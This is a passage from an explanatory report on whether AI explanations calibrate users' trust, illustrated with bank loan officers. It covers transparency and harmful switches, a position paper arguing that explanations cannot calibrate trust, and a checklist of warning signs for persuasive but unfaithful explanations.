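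On average, each person switched from a right answer to a wrong one about once, and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times. After the task, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was and how much responsibility it had for the outcome. The researchers then estimated how perceived transparency was related to harmful switches:

| Connection between perceived transparency and harmful switches | Estimated effect |
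|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through greater trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through giving the AI more responsibility | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches, which is the direct effect designers hope for. But people who found the AI more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with more harmful switches. The total effect on helpful switches, 0.174, was almost the same as the total effect on harmful ones. People who found the AI transparent therefore seem to have been more willing to follow it in general, but no better at choosing when to follow it.

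These estimates do not prove that explanations caused the harm. The researchers randomly assigned who saw explanations, but not who found the AI transparent. Participants also answered the questions after they had finished, so those who had often followed the AI may have called it competent to justify doing so. Seeing explanations, which was randomized, had a much weaker relationship with harmful switches (a correlation of 0.105) and helpful ones (0.039), and with 200 people, either correlation could be due to chance.

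The bank could still test two measures based on the finding about responsibility. Matschak and colleagues suggest reminding users that the final decision is theirs, and asking them to justify any change to their first judgement, but they did not test either measure.

### The argument that explanations cannot calibrate trust

In a February 2026 position paper, Afroogh and 48 co-authors list five "false assumptions" of explainable AI, including the belief that explanations can calibrate users' trust. The paper is about post-hoc explanations of complex models, including the reasons language models give for their own answers. They do not object to models that people can read directly.

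Their case has three main parts:

- *People respond to the presence of an explanation.* Afroogh and colleagues cite research in which people took explanations as "a general signal of competence" and did not judge each one on its content. When the AI was wrong, people in that research did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.
- *Explanations cannot be both accurate and simple.* A full account of a neural network would overwhelm most users, and a simple account leaves out or misstates what the network did.
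- *Explaining one model with another leads nowhere.* As Rudin also argues, a simpler model that matched the original completely could replace it. If the match is incomplete, someone has to explain how the two differ, which takes a third model, and so on without end.

They would rather have qualified experts test and certify AI systems. They compare this to paracetamol, which people have taken safely for decades because clinical testing showed that it works, although scientists do not fully understand how.

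Some of their evidence is about the level of trust, not its calibration. For example, they list cases in which explanations lowered trust as signs that explanations "backfire", although they acknowledge that lower trust can be a success if users learn when not to rely on a system. If explanations often fail to raise trust, that is a problem for companies that want more customers, but not for a bank that wants its officers to trust the model less when it is wrong.

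The argument about endless explanations assumes that an incomplete explanation is useless until someone explains its gaps. But the bank can measure how useful an explanation is without knowing why it sometimes fails. In the earlier example, explanations looked sensible beside 90% of right recommendations and 60% of wrong ones. Suppose one explanation in ten is now unfaithful, and that these look sensible 90% of the time whether the advice is right or wrong. Explanations would then look sensible beside 63% of wrong recommendations overall:

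| | All explanations as in the earlier example | One in ten unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic value of a sensible explanation | 1.50 | 1.43 |
| Probability that the advice is right, if the explanation looks sensible | 86% | 85% |
| Probability that the advice is right, if it looks odd | 50% | 52% |

Unfaithful explanations weaken the signal but do not destroy it. The objection is stronger when the bank cannot measure the signal, or when a new model or a different group of applicants makes old measurements unreliable.

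The claim that people ignore an explanation's content fits many of the experiments above, but not all. In Cohen and colleagues' test with law-school admission questions, a language model's reasons helped people both follow right advice and correct wrong advice. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) reports a benefit for image classification, but its appendix shows mistakes that users still made. With one classifier, for instance, 15 users failed to reject a wrong identification of a California gull as a western gull. The two birds have many matching parts, so an explanation that points out matches probably looks convincing even when the answer is wrong.

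These positive results show that explanations can improve people's judgement, but not that they usually do. The studies measured reliance more often than trust.

The safeguards that Afroogh and colleagues recommend also resemble explanations. They suggest asking users "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?" When users' trust was high, Srinivasan and Thomason gave them an answer to much the same question, and the users then accepted wrong advice less often. The disagreement may be limited to explanations that only defend the AI's answer.

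Certification can't replace explanations entirely, because it shows how reliable a system is overall, not whether a particular recommendation is right. Clinical trials show that paracetamol helps most people, but a doctor still has to find out whether it has helped a particular patient. Similarly, a loan officer who uses explanations to pick out doubtful recommendations can do better than one who knows only the model's overall accuracy.

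The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the argument, that adding a post-hoc explanation does not calibrate trust by itself. Designers should assume that an explanation will not calibrate trust until a test with users shows otherwise.

### Warning signs of an explanation that only persuades

Some tests of an explanation don't involve users. Afroogh and colleagues describe work by Adebayo and colleagues (2018), who randomly changed the settings of image-recognition models and found that some explanation methods still produced similar-looking heatmaps. Heatmaps that barely change when the model does cannot show what the model has learned. Afroogh and colleagues also recount an example from Rudin in which a method highlighted almost the same parts of a picture of a dog to explain why it might be a husky and why it might be a flute.

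Other tests compare real explanations with false ones. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test that used false explanations of an AI's recommended insulin doses. The researchers made them by shuffling the patient's details and their supposed contributions to the dose, and experts checked that no combination happened to describe a rare but real situation. Clinicians chose a dose alone, then with the AI's recommendation, and then with the false explanation, without knowing that it was false. This method only tests whether people notice nonsense, so the bank would also need false explanations that sound sensible, such as the one about time at an address.

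The bank can use this checklist before officers start using an explanation, and again whenever it changes the model:

| Warning sign | How to check |
|---|---|
| The explanation hardly changes when the model does | Run the explanation method on a copy of the model with randomised settings |
| The method defends either recommendation equally well | Ask it to justify both approval and refusal for the same applicant, and have officers compare the results |
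| The explanation matches the model's outputs but leaves out an input that might be unfair | Change only that input and see whether the recommendation changes |
| Explanations look as sensible beside wrong advice as beside right advice | Have officers rate explanations of old cases without knowing the outcomes, then calculate the diagnostic value |
| False explanations work as well as real ones | Give some officers shuffled explanations of past applications, and tell them afterwards |
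| Trust rises as much for a weak model as for a good one | Test the same explanation method with both, and compare officers' estimates with each model's accuracy |
| Officers follow more right advice and more wrong advice | Report the two rates separately, and check whether d′ has risen |
| Officers say they understand the model but cannot predict its mistakes | Ask them to pick out the applications that it will get wrong |
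| Officers treat the decision as the model's | Ask them to explain a recent decision, and note whether they give any reason besides the recommendation |
| Officers never overrule the model because of its explanation | Read the reasons they recorded for overruling it |
| The design team chose the explanation because users liked it | Compare how much users liked it when the advice was right and when it was wrong |
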